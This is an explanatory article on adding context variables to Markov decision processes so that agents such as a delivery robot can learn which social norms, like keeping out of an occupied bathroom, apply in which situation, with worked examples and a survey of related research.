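# Context in Markov decision processes: how agents can learn which norms apply in which situation

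## What are a Markov decision process, a norm and a context?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and receives numerical rewards. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers who want robots to respect social and legal rules also use MDPs, but they face the difficulty that most such rules apply only some of the time. For example, a household robot should keep out of the bathroom while somebody is using it, but may enter when it is empty. Several groups have therefore added a context to the MDP, which is a description of the circumstances that determines which rules are in force at a given moment. The MDP has a settled definition, but papers on the subject differ in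 what they mean by "norm" and "context".

### The decision process

An MDP has five parts, which papers usually list as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates them with a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ is what the agent keeps track of in order to do its job. For the can-collecting robot it is the charge of the battery, high or low.
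- $A$ is the set of actions. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back and recharge.
- $T$ is the transition function: $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A search that begins on a high charge may leave the charge high or run it down to low, each with some fixed probability.
- $R$ is the reward function: $R(s,a,s')$ is the number that the agent receives for that move. The robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.
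- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

Definitions of the reward function vary slightly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines it as depending only on the state and the action, while others use the state alone. Including the next state $s'$ is convenient for norms, because a penalty can then apply to entering a room without having to recur for every moment spent inside it.

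The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. If $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Setting $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting, is allowed when every run is sure to end, because the sum of rewards is then finite.

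The word "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend on the present state and action and, given those, on nothing that happened earlier. Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. Whoever builds the model must therefore make sure that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery drained faster after several searches in a row, for example, the charge level alone would not be enough, and the modeller would have to add the number of recent searches to the state.

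A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent can judge an action by its Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the return it can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Because the Q-value includes later rewards, an action that brings a high immediate reward can still have a low Q-value if it leads to large penalties three steps later.

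The Q-values of a state and of the states that can follow it are tied together, and the Bellman equation expresses the tie. For the best possible policy, whose values carry a star, it reads

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'\in A}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states in which the agent might land. Sutton and Barto compute these values for a five-by-five grid with a discount factor of 0.9. Any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to a particular square on the bottom edge. The best return from that bottom square is 16.0, so the value of a move out of the special square is 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4.

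(A reader who turns to the central paper on norms and context, by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, will find this equation with $Q^\pi$ on both sides. The maximum inside it makes it the equation for the optimal values all the same.)

Once the agent has $Q^*$, it no longer needs to look ahead. It follows an optimal policy by taking an action with the highest value in each state. $Q^*$ is hard to compute because the equation is a system of equations, one for every pair of state and action, and the number of states can be enormous. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years on a fast computer. Putting more information into the state can make the system even larger.

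Reinforcement learning lets an agent that does not know $T$ and $R$ in advance improve its policy from the rewards it experiences. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations of an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

### Norms

In an MDP, the reward is the only place to express what people want from the agent. Sutton and Barto warn that it should convey what to achieve, not how to achieve it, so the designer should reward a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces. It is still reasonable to put a norm into the reward, even though it restricts how the agent does its job, because following the norm is part of what people want. For example, they want others to keep out of an occupied bathroom for its own sake, whatever the errand.

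A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission that has social or legal backing and conditions under which it applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives traffic law as a legal example, queuing as a social one, and fairness in automated decisions as an ethical one. Social norms grow out of repeated behaviour and fade when nobody follows them (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*), whereas a group agrees on legal norms explicitly. Engineers of artificial agents have mostly worked with explicit norms, which they can write into the system.

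A norm needs more detail than "do not do X". Winikoff and colleagues use a five-part format, in which the rule about train tickets becomes "a passenger (to whom it applies) must (its force) have a valid ticket (its aim) when riding public transport (its condition), or else pay a fine". Work on norms in MDPs divides them in much the same way. *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, 2018) gives a norm the following parts, filled in here for the bathroom:

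| Part | What it settles | The bathroom norm |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Obligation, prohibition or permission | Prohibition |
| Content | The situation that the norm is about | The robot is in the bathroom |
| Activation condition | When the norm comes into force | A person is inside |
| Deactivation condition | When it lapses | The person has left |
| Sanction | The penalty for a violation | A negative reward |
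| Priority | Its rank against other norms | Matters only if another norm conflicts with it |

Their full definition also includes the authority that issued the norm and the set of states in which it can apply at all, though they add that a given application may not need every element.

Winikoff and colleagues leave permissions out because, unlike the other modalities, they do not constrain behaviour. It is hard to see what a permission alone would add to a reward function, since nobody can violate it. A permission makes a difference when another norm prohibits the same thing. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues count this as a conflict between norms, just as when one norm obliges the robot to be in the bathroom and another prohibits it.

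Most of the later work depends on activation. A norm exists for as long as a community upholds it, but it binds the agent only while it is active, from when its activation condition is met until its deactivation condition is met. Alcaraz adds exceptions. A further fact may stop a norm from applying even though its conditions hold, and another fact may reinstate it.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues define a sanction as a penalty, which is a negative number for a given move from one state to another, together with a restriction on what the agent may do afterwards. For example, a driver who commits a traffic offence can be fined and also lose their licence. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012), the timing of sanctions depends on the norm's modality. An obligation has a deadline, and an agent that misses it is sanctioned once. A reviewer who does not return a paper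 on time, for instance, goes on the conference's blacklist. Under a prohibition, the agent is sanctioned every time it does the prohibited thing.

An agent can still violate a norm. In an early MDP model by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, the agent breaks a norm whenever it expects more reward from doing so than from complying, even after counting the sanction. Many authors consider this a merit. Winikoff and colleagues recall people who left home during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their family, and argue that norms are useful to designers partly because agents can break them in such cases. The drawback is that compliance depends on the size of the penalty, so somebody has to choose it well.

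When active norms contradict each other, their priority determines which one the agent follows. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues assign each norm a whole number, with 1 as the highest priority, and the agent complies with the higher-priority norm and violates the other. Alechina and colleagues instead rank norms by their sanctions, so a norm is more important the more the agent wants to avoid its sanction. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that fixed ranks are a simplification, since the order of importance may itself vary with context and culture.

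The notation in these papers can confuse a reader who compares them. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use P for prohibition and F for permission, while both Alcaraz and Alechina's group use F for what is forbidden. The 2018 paper uses π, the usual symbol for a policy, for a norm's priority. Guo and colleagues changed the priority symbol to ρ.

### Context

Activation conditions have to refer to something, and in the bathroom norm they refer to the presence of another person. This is not a fact about the robot's job, and the robot can do nothing about it. Guo and colleagues build their definition of context on examples of this sort. For a self-driving car they mention the weather, accidents and road blocks. Context, in their sense, consists of environmental factors that

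- affect which norms are active and which take precedence,
- are independent of the task, and
- are not under the agent's control.

The context at time $t$ is $c_t$, and the context space $C$ is the set of all values that the context can take. In one simulated scenario, an agent carries drinks and snacks across a room at a cocktail party. The state is the agent's location, and the context is whether each guest wants to be served at that moment.

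The definition of context excludes the can-collecting robot's battery charge, which belongs in the state because it changes with what the robot does and limits how much work the robot can do. Other cases are harder to classify. A road block may activate a norm about diversions, but it also closes a road, which matters to a car trying to reach an address. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the context is independent of the task. This assumption helps them treat the context as something the agent observes and never has to predict.

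Other researchers drop one or more of the three conditions. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a thesis from the same research group, counts the agent's assigned task as part of the context and criticises earlier work for distinguishing norms by location alone. This seems reasonable, since a robot sent to clean the bathroom has a reason to be there that a robot carrying a parcel does not. Alcaraz studies agents whose own actions can bring about the exception that suspends a norm, so the circumstances are no longer outside the agent's control. An older model, the context-sensitive MDP that Balkenius and co-workers developed in the early 2000s, has no norms. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the context selects a reward function and a transition function, so it can change the effects of the agent's actions as well as their rewards.

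Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2018) use "normative context" to mean the situation that a norm obliges, prohibits or permits, which the table above lists as the norm's content. Their example is the robot's own location in the bedroom or the bathroom. By the definition of Guo and colleagues, this location would be state, because it is part of the robot's task and the robot changes it by moving.

### A delivery robot at a fork

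In this invented example, a robot delivering a parcel reaches a fork. The route through a bathroom takes 2 steps to the destination, and the route through the hall takes 5. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and the robot cannot turn back once it has chosen a route. A norm prohibits it from entering the bathroom while a person is inside, which happens 20% of the time. The sanction for breaking the norm subtracts a further 10, once, on entry.

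The state $s$ is the robot's position, which can be the fork, the bathroom, one of four places along the hall, or the destination. The robot has a choice only at the fork, and its moves always succeed, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The task reward, which is the reward for the job before any norm is applied, is −1 per step. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), but their total stays finite because both routes end. There is only one norm, so its priority doesn't matter.

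The context $c$ has two values, so $C$ = {occupied, free}. It meets all three conditions of Guo and colleagues. Occupancy determines whether the norm is active, it does not change the length of either route, and the robot cannot influence it. Position and occupancy also vary separately, so the robot at the fork is in the same state $s$ whether the bathroom is occupied or free.

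## Why do norms need context?

A context-blind agent's policy depends only on the state. If the delivery robot is context-blind, it has to act the same way at the fork whether or not somebody is in the bathroom, because the only information it can use is its own position. It may learn from experience that the bathroom is occupied 20% of the time, but it cannot tell whether the bathroom is occupied now.

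### A robot that cannot see who is inside

With a sanction of 10, the context-blind robot compares two averages. The hall is worth −5. The bathroom route costs 2 steps plus a sanction on one trip in five, so its value is

$$-2 - 0.2 \times 10 = -4$$

The robot therefore goes through the bathroom every time, as it would without the norm, and the sanction only lowers its reward.

A larger penalty stops the robot from disturbing anyone, but it also causes unnecessary detours. If the sanction is 20, the bathroom route is worth −2 − 0.2 × 20 = −6, so the robot always takes the longer route through the hall, even though the bathroom is empty on four trips out of five.

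Suppose instead that the sanction stays at 10 and the robot has a sensor that detects whether the bathroom is occupied. When somebody is inside, the bathroom route is worth −12 and the hall −5, so the robot takes the hall. When the room is free, the bathroom route is worth −2 and the robot takes that. Its average reward is

$$0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times (-5) = -2.6$$

| Agent | Sanction | Route when free | Route when occupied | Average reward |
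|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 10 | Bathroom | Bathroom | −4 |
| Context-blind | 20 | Hall | Hall | −5 |
| Sees the context | 10 | Bathroom | Hall | −2.6 |

No penalty $p$ makes the context-blind robot behave as in the last row. The robot prefers the bathroom when $-2 - 0.2p > -5$, which means $p < 15$, and it prefers the hall when $p > 15$. At $p = 15$ the two routes have equal value, and the robot may choose at random. Let $q$ be the probability that it picks the bathroom. The desired behaviour needs $q = 0$ when the bathroom is occupied and $q = 1$ when it is free, but $q$ cannot depend on occupancy, so it is the same in both cases whatever the penalty.

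The penalty is also easier to set for the robot with the sensor. That robot keeps out of an occupied bathroom whenever $p$ is more than 3, the number of steps the shortcut saves. For the context-blind robot, the threshold is 3 divided by the probability that the room is occupied, so it changes from building to building. With a penalty of 10, this robot always uses the bathroom if it is occupied 20% of the time, and never uses it if it is occupied 40% of the time. The designer would have to adjust the penalty for each building and still accept either intrusions or needless detours.

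### Four ways in which norms depend on context

In the robot example, a circumstance switches the norm on, and the agent only has to know whether the activation condition holds.

An exception can also suspend, or defeat, a norm that is otherwise active. Suppose the person in the bathroom has fallen and is calling for help. The activation condition is still met because someone is inside, but the robot may now go in. A designer could write the exception into the activation condition ("a person is inside and has not called for help"), but the condition would grow with each new kind of emergency, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. Either way, the context has to include signs of an emergency as well as occupancy.

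Sometimes two norms conflict, and which one prevails depends on the circumstances. In the cocktail party that Guo and colleagues simulate, the agent should go to guests who want a drink or a snack and avoid disturbing the others. If two guests on opposite sides of the room want a drink at the same moment, the agent cannot go to both, and Guo and colleagues expect it to serve the nearer one first, so the order depends on where everyone is standing. However, the agent must still serve the other guest, whereas a defeated norm no longer applies and so cannot be violated.

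Norms may differ by role, place or culture. A waitress is supposed to walk into the restaurant's kitchen and a diner is not. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this in its definition of a norm, which includes the community that holds the norm, how strongly its members demand or forbid the action, and how many of them comply. In the paper's experiments, a context is a scene together with a role, such as a waitress in a restaurant. The strength of the demand separates norms from shared habits. People demand that others queue at the coffee shop, but they don't demand that others put milk in their coffee, even though many people do.

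The designer can set a robot's country, and often its role, in advance because these stay the same for the whole run. But the robot has to observe whether someone is in the bathroom, because that can change from one time step to the next.

### How much people's norms vary by situation

Examples like these are easy to invent, and they do not show how much people's norms vary. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of four scenes each, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a bathroom. Participants had up to a minute per scene to type actions. Some typed what one is "supposed to do here", and others what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers took the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each scene, which gave 80 prescriptions (obligations) and 80 prohibitions. Of these, 70 prescriptions and 37 prohibitions made the top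 ten for only one scene.

These counts probably exaggerate the differences between scenes, because nobody can list every norm in a minute, and a norm that missed the top ten for the boardroom may still apply there. Malle and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study, in which 100 people looked at four scenes and judged whether particular norms applied. On average, more than 90% of them accepted a prescription that others had named for the scene, but about half also accepted one that the researchers had taken from another scene. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions, though still statistically significant. Prescriptions therefore seem to depend on the scene more than prohibitions do, although the stock example in the literature is a prohibition. The pictures varied only the scene and the role, however, so the study did not measure how much other details matter, such as whether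 somebody is in the bathroom.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson et al., 2025) compares the effects of situation and culture in a much larger survey. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a party. Each of 25,422 people in 90 societies rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The ratings varied far more across situations than across societies. For example, Eriksson says in Mälardalen University's summary, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (MDU, 2025), that people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate in the street.

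The size of the contrast depends partly on which situations were chosen. A funeral and a party differ about as much as everyday situations can, and a survey of ten kinds of office would presumably have found less variation. The participants were also convenience samples, with an average age of 27 and more than half of them students, and the researchers collected ratings of behaviour without observing any. Even so, the pattern was similar across societies, which would be hard to explain if situations made little difference.

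Eriksson and colleagues also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The behaviour itself accounted for 91% of the variation between combinations of behaviour and situation in how often people chose vulgarity, but only 40% for inconsiderateness and 21% for lack of sense. A norm against vulgar behaviour may therefore need little information about the situation. People would presumably object to walking in on someone in a bathroom, which the survey did not include, because it is inconsiderate, and that objection does depend on circumstances.

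Societies differed in how strict they were. Those that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms overall, but they were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Norms had also shifted slightly but consistently since an earlier survey from 2000 to 2003. Headphones, for example, had become more acceptable in 21 of the 22 societies compared. A designer who writes down a robot's norms for one country will have to revise them for use in another, and eventually update them for the original country as its norms change.

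### Does a library make people quiet?

Psychologists have also made the bolder claim that a place can trigger the appropriate behaviour automatically. Aarts and Dijksterhuis, in *The Silence of the Library* (2003), showed students a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform. They told some of those who saw the library, and everyone who saw the platform, that they would visit the place afterwards. In an experiment with 50 students, those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" faster than those who had only looked at its picture (524 milliseconds against 568). In another, 69 students read words aloud. Those who expected to visit the library averaged 83.2 decibels, compared with about 84.5 for the other two groups. In a third, with 42 students, those who saw a picture of an exclusive restaurant cleared away the crumbs of a biscuit 1.8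 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those who saw the railway platform.

If these results held up, they would suggest that a norm comes to mind only when the situation matters to what a person is about to do. For example, someone who walks past a library on the way to lunch would have no reason to whisper. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) reports two further experiments on whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but they came from the same researchers and so are not an independent check.

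The wider record of such experiments is poor. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 close replications of social priming, the supposed effect of incidental cues on what people think and do. Twelve of the 18 replications involving an author of the original study succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. One well-known failure concerned another of Dijksterhuis's findings, that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia than thinking about football hooligans. In the *Registered Replication Report* on that study, 23 laboratories tested 4,493 people and found a difference of 0.14%. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical review of a related experiment, priming theorists have largely abandoned the research.

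No one seems to have independently replicated the library experiments, so their results on speech and crumbs deserve little confidence. The word-recognition result is somewhat safer. Mac Giolla and colleagues distinguish social priming from the older finding that people recognise a word faster after a related one, and their review does not cover effects limited to word recognition.

The designer of an MDP needs to know what people expect in a library. The MDP does not depend on whether a picture of a library makes people lower their voices. A pilot survey by Aarts and Dijksterhuis gives more useful evidence about those expectations. They asked 66 students how strongly the people who matter to them think one should be silent in a library, and the average answer was 9.0 out of 10. This was also the only answer in the survey that independently predicted how silent the students said they were.

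Surroundings can also change whether people follow a norm, even when the norm itself stays the same. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) studied littering in natural settings and distinguished what most people approve of from what most people do. In one experiment that Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe, students who found handbills in their mailboxes dropped more of them on a floor already covered in handbills than on a clean one. They littered least when the floor was clean except for a piece of watermelon. Presumably nobody approved of littering in any of these rooms, so an agent that learned norms by watching the students could wrongly conclude that littering is allowed where the floor is already dirty.

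### Are the principles the same everywhere?

One could object that the norm never changes. "Respect people's privacy" holds in every building, and the only thing that varies is whether anyone is there whose privacy the robot could invade. Context would then be a matter of fact, and the norm would not need it.

The survey by Eriksson and colleagues gives this view some support. They split the societies into two halves by moral outlook and compared people's objections to the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People with quite different values agree closely on what is wrong with, say, laughing out loud in a library. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that societies differ in how much weight they give these concerns, not in what the behaviours mean to them.

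The robot must still sense whether the bathroom is occupied even if the designer replaces the bathroom norm with a universal one, which subtracts 10 whenever the robot invades somebody's privacy. Entering the bathroom invades privacy only if somebody is inside, so the reward still depends on occupancy as well as position. For the context-blind robot, the bathroom route is still worth −4 and the hall −5, so it intrudes just as often as before. The designer has only moved occupancy from the norm's activation condition into the definition of an invasion of privacy.

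A universal principle also leaves open what the robot should do. Malle and colleagues distinguish norms, which are instructions to act in a particular way, from values such as honesty and loyalty, which people can live up to in many ways. Respecting privacy might mean knocking, waiting or taking another route, and what people expect may depend on the place. Societies that share a concern may also weigh it differently, which affects the size of the penalties in the reward function. Even if "respect local customs" counts as a universal principle, the robot still has to find out what the local customs are.

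The objection is more persuasive for situations that nobody listed in advance. A robot with only a rule about bathrooms has no guidance at the door of a hospital changing room. If it also represented the reason for the rule, it could work out that it should stay outside, provided it could tell that someone was getting changed.

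## How is a context variable added to a Markov decision process?

The delivery robot with a sensor does better than the context-blind robot because it can use one more fact when choosing a route. Adding that fact to the MDP takes four changes.

1. Choose a context space $C$. For the robot, $C$ = {occupied, free}. If several circumstances matter, $c$ becomes a list with an entry for each, such as who is in the bathroom, what time it is and whether an alarm is ringing.
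2. Let the reward depend on the context, so that $R(s,a)$ becomes $R(s,a,c)$. The next state can stay in the formula, as $R(s,a,s',c)$, but the robot does not need it because its moves always succeed.
3. Let the policy depend on the context, so that $\pi(a|s)$ becomes $\pi(a|s,c)$. Otherwise the agent would still be context-blind.
4. Specify how the context changes. It might stay the same for a whole run, vary at random from one step to the next, or respond to what the agent does.

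At the fork, the new reward function has the following values:

| Action at the fork | Reward if free | Reward if occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the bathroom | −1 | −11 |
| Enter the hall | −1 | −1 |

The transition function does not change, because the robot is physically able to enter an occupied bathroom.

When the policy is a neural network, programmers usually add $c$ to the list of numbers that describes the state and feed the combined list into the network. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026), this works better with some learning algorithms than with others. Alternatively, a second network can take the context as input and produce the policy network's weights, so that the context changes how the agent responds to every state.

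Most of the disagreement between papers concerns the fourth change, and whether the context may alter the transition function too.

### One time step

The model of Guo and colleagues has the most detailed account of what happens to norms within a step. Its full name is the Context-Sensitive Modular Normative MDP, and its parts are $(C, S, A, T, \phi_a, \{R_k\}, \gamma)$. There are $K$ norms. $R_0$ is the task reward, and each of the functions $R_1$ to $R_K$ belongs to one norm. The activation function $\phi_a(s,c)$ gives a score to the task and to every norm. At time $t$:

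1. The agent observes the state $s_t$ and the context $c_t$.
2. It computes the activation scores. None is negative and they sum to 1, so any weight that one norm gains comes off the task or the other norms.
3. It finds the reward function in force. Depending on the scenario, this is either the weighted sum $\sum_k \phi_a(s_t,c_t)_k R_k$ or the one $R_k$ with the highest score.
4. It takes an action from the optimal policy for that reward function.
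5. The environment produces $s_{t+1}$ and $c_{t+1}$, and the agent starts again.

For the delivery robot, let $R_0$ be −1 for every step, and let $R_1$ be the same except that arriving in the bathroom gives −11. The robot uses whichever function has the higher score. Suppose it reaches the fork while somebody is in the bathroom. It observes $s$ = fork and $c$ = occupied, and finds that $R_1$, the reward function for the norm, has the higher score. Under $R_1$ the hall is the better route, so the robot enters the hall. If it observes at the next step that the bathroom is free, it switches back to $R_0$, but it cannot turn round, so it completes the detour.

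Each $R_k$ depends only on the state, and the context affects the reward only through the scores. A designer with two norms therefore needs three reward functions, no matter how many values the context can take.

### The origins of the idea

The earliest work that Guo and colleagues build on came from the study of animal learning. In 2000, Balkenius and Morén published a model of how context modulates classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to predict a reward without having to choose an action. *Cognitive modeling with context sensitive reinforcement learning* (Balkenius and Winberg, 2004) extended the idea to choosing actions.

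Their starting point was a series of experiments by Bouton in which rats learned a response in one setting, A, and kept giving it in a second setting, B. Bouton then had the rats unlearn the response in B. They gave it again when they returned to A, and also in a third setting that was new to them. The rats had apparently learned the response for all settings and then made an exception for B.

Balkenius and Winberg reproduced this pattern by changing Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects its estimates of the Q-values after each reward. They describe the state by features $s_i$ and the context by features $c_k$. A weight $w_{ij}$ links state feature $i$ to action $j$, and each context feature can inhibit that link by an amount $u_{ijk}$:

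$$Q(c,s,a_j)=\sum_i s_i\, w_{ij}\prod_k (1-c_k u_{ijk})$$

In the simplest version, a better-than-expected reward raises $w$, which counts in every context. A worse-than-expected reward raises the inhibition $u$, but only for the agent's current context. If $w$ is 1 and $u$ for context B has grown to 1, the response is worth 0 in B and still 1 elsewhere.

The program learned a task in which people see 1, 3, 111 or 333 and answer either "How many?" or "What digit?". With the question as the context, it answered every item correctly after 29 trials. After about 600 cards of practice, it also did about as well as an average person on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. The program wasn't told the rule in that test, so it picked a context at random and tried another whenever it made a mistake.

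The 2004 paper treats context as a second input to a learning algorithm, and in its experiments the correct response depends on the context. It does not contain the family of MDPs, one for each context, that Guo and colleagues attribute to this line of work. Balkenius and Zücker Björne (2004), in *Cognitive development in context*, then extended the algorithm to identify which features of the environment make up the context.

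The rats' strategy works poorly for learning prohibitions. Suppose the context includes the building, and a robot learns from penalties at home to keep out of an occupied bathroom. In an unfamiliar office, nothing inhibits the robot from entering one, so it walks in on somebody and has to learn the norm again.

### Contexts that stay fixed for an episode

The family of MDPs that Guo and colleagues describe does appear in Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP is a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ assigns to every context an MDP of its own:

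$$\mathcal{M}(c)=(S,\,A,\,T^c,\,R^c,\,\mu^c)$$

All the members share the same states and actions, but they can differ in their transition function $T^c$, their reward function $R^c$ and their starting-state probabilities $\mu^c$. The environment chooses a context at the start of each episode (one run of the task from beginning to end) and keeps it until the episode ends.

Hallak and colleagues were motivated by websites, where a visitor's age, gender and device affect how they respond to an advertisement. The site often lacks this information and has to infer it from the visitor's clicks. The word "context" comes from contextual bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner sees some information, makes a single choice and receives a reward, with no later states to consider.

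They also explain why they did not add the context to the state. A visitor's age does not change during a visit, so the larger state space would split into separate parts, one for each age, with no transitions between them. A separate transition function for each context represents the same information more compactly. This argument applies only to contexts that stay fixed, so it does not apply to the bathroom, which can go from free to occupied and back during one delivery.

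When the context is hidden, the agent loses some reward in every episode until it identifies the context. Hallak and colleagues' algorithm sorts past episodes into groups, explores at the start of a new episode, assigns the episode to a group and then follows the best policy for that group. Its total loss, compared with an agent that knows every context, therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the agent can see the context and there are only a few possible values, it can learn a separate model for each.

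*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) studies contexts that the agent can see. Its main example is medical treatment, where the context is a set of measurements that a doctor takes beforehand. The agent reads the context and chooses a policy for the whole episode. The sequence of contexts can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary.

No two patients have exactly the same measurements, so the agent has to generalise. Modi and colleagues assume that similar contexts have similar MDPs. For the reward, with $d$ as the distance between two contexts, this means

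$$|R^{c_1}(s,a)-R^{c_2}(s,a)|\le L\,d(c_1,c_2)$$

with a matching condition on the transition function. The agent can then pool its experience of patients whose measurements are close together. Even so, Modi and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which any algorithm does badly must grow at least in proportion to the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the context space, and that number rises exponentially with the number of measurements.

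Norms often have sharp boundaries that do not fit this assumption. If a building's quiet hours begin at 10 p.m., drilling is acceptable at 9.59 and prohibited at 10.01. The constant $L$ would have to be very large to allow for that jump, and the neighbourhoods in which the agent can pool its experience shrink as $L$ grows.

Modi and colleagues propose a more manageable version for cases with more structure. The MDP for each context is a mixture of a few base MDPs, and the context is the set of mixing weights, which sum to 1. Guo and colleagues' model similarly uses a weighted sum of reward functions, but its agent has to compute the weights from the state and context.

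Many recent papers still fix the context for an episode. Sahraei Ardakani and Song (2026) do so in *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method that orders training contexts from easy to hard. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) does the same for contexts that the agent can observe. In *When to ASK* (2026), the context identifies a version of the environment and may be hidden from the agent. These papers are mainly about whether a policy that works in some versions of a task also works in others.

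Context can also restrict the agent's actions without changing the reward or the dynamics. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the context determines only the probabilities of the starting states and which actions are admissible in each state. A norm encoded this way would remove the bathroom route from the robot's options whenever the room is occupied. The designer would not have to choose a penalty for breaking the norm, but the robot could not go in to help someone who had fallen unless the designer had included emergencies in the context.

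### Contexts that change during the task

Biedenkapp argues that researchers should stop treating context as static. His example is a self-driving car that leaves Germany, whose motorways have no general speed limit, and enters a neighbouring country that has one. He divides contexts into those that the environment imposes, such as gravity or the type of terrain, and those that arise from the agent's own behaviour, such as the charge of its battery. The first kind mostly stays constant but occasionally changes abruptly, while the second changes gradually. Guo and colleagues' definition excludes the second kind.

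In Guo and colleagues' model, the context can change at every step, but the agent's actions do not affect it. When they calculate the probability of a demonstration, they include a factor $p(c_t)$ for the context at time $t$. This factor does not depend on the previous context, so, taken literally, the model implies that a bathroom that is occupied now is no more likely than usual to be occupied a second later. The simplification does not harm learning, because the factor does not involve the quantities the agent has to learn, but it leaves the agent unable to anticipate a change in context.

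Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, model the persistence of contexts explicitly. Their examples are changes in the weather that affect a car's grip, and faults that weaken a drone's motors. The contexts form a Markov chain, in which context $j$ gives way to context $i$ with probability $\rho_{ji}$. The agent cannot see the context, so it keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability for each possible context, and updates it after every move:

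$$b'_i \;\propto\; T_i(s,a,s')\sum_j \rho_{ji}\,b_j$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of the next context, based on the previous belief. The factor $T_i(s,a,s')$ then gives more weight to contexts in which the transition the agent just experienced was likely. If a car skids, for example, ice becomes more probable. The agent's policy depends on its state and its belief.

A robot cannot use this update to learn which norms are in force. Whether somebody is in the bathroom does not affect how the robot moves, so $T_i$ is the same for both contexts and cancels out. The robot's belief that the room is occupied would settle at 20%. Hallak and colleagues assume for simplicity that rewards do not depend on the context, and they also infer it from transitions, so their analysis has the same limitation. A robot that could not see inside would have to learn about the occupant from the sanction,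 after breaking the norm.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, let the context depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions. Their main application is a system that recommends films or other items, whose users become more or less trusting as the recommendations accumulate. Storing the whole history would be impractical. In one version, the agent instead keeps a running total, in which past events count for less the longer ago they happened:

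$$\sigma_t=\sum_{l=0}^{t-1}\alpha^{\,t-l-1}f_l(s_l,a_l,c_l)$$

Here $f_l$ measures the effect of the event at time $l$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the effect fades. The total determines the probability of each possible context. This could model a guest at a party who grows more irritated with each interruption and calms down if left alone. The robot's own actions would then help activate a norm against disturbing the guest.

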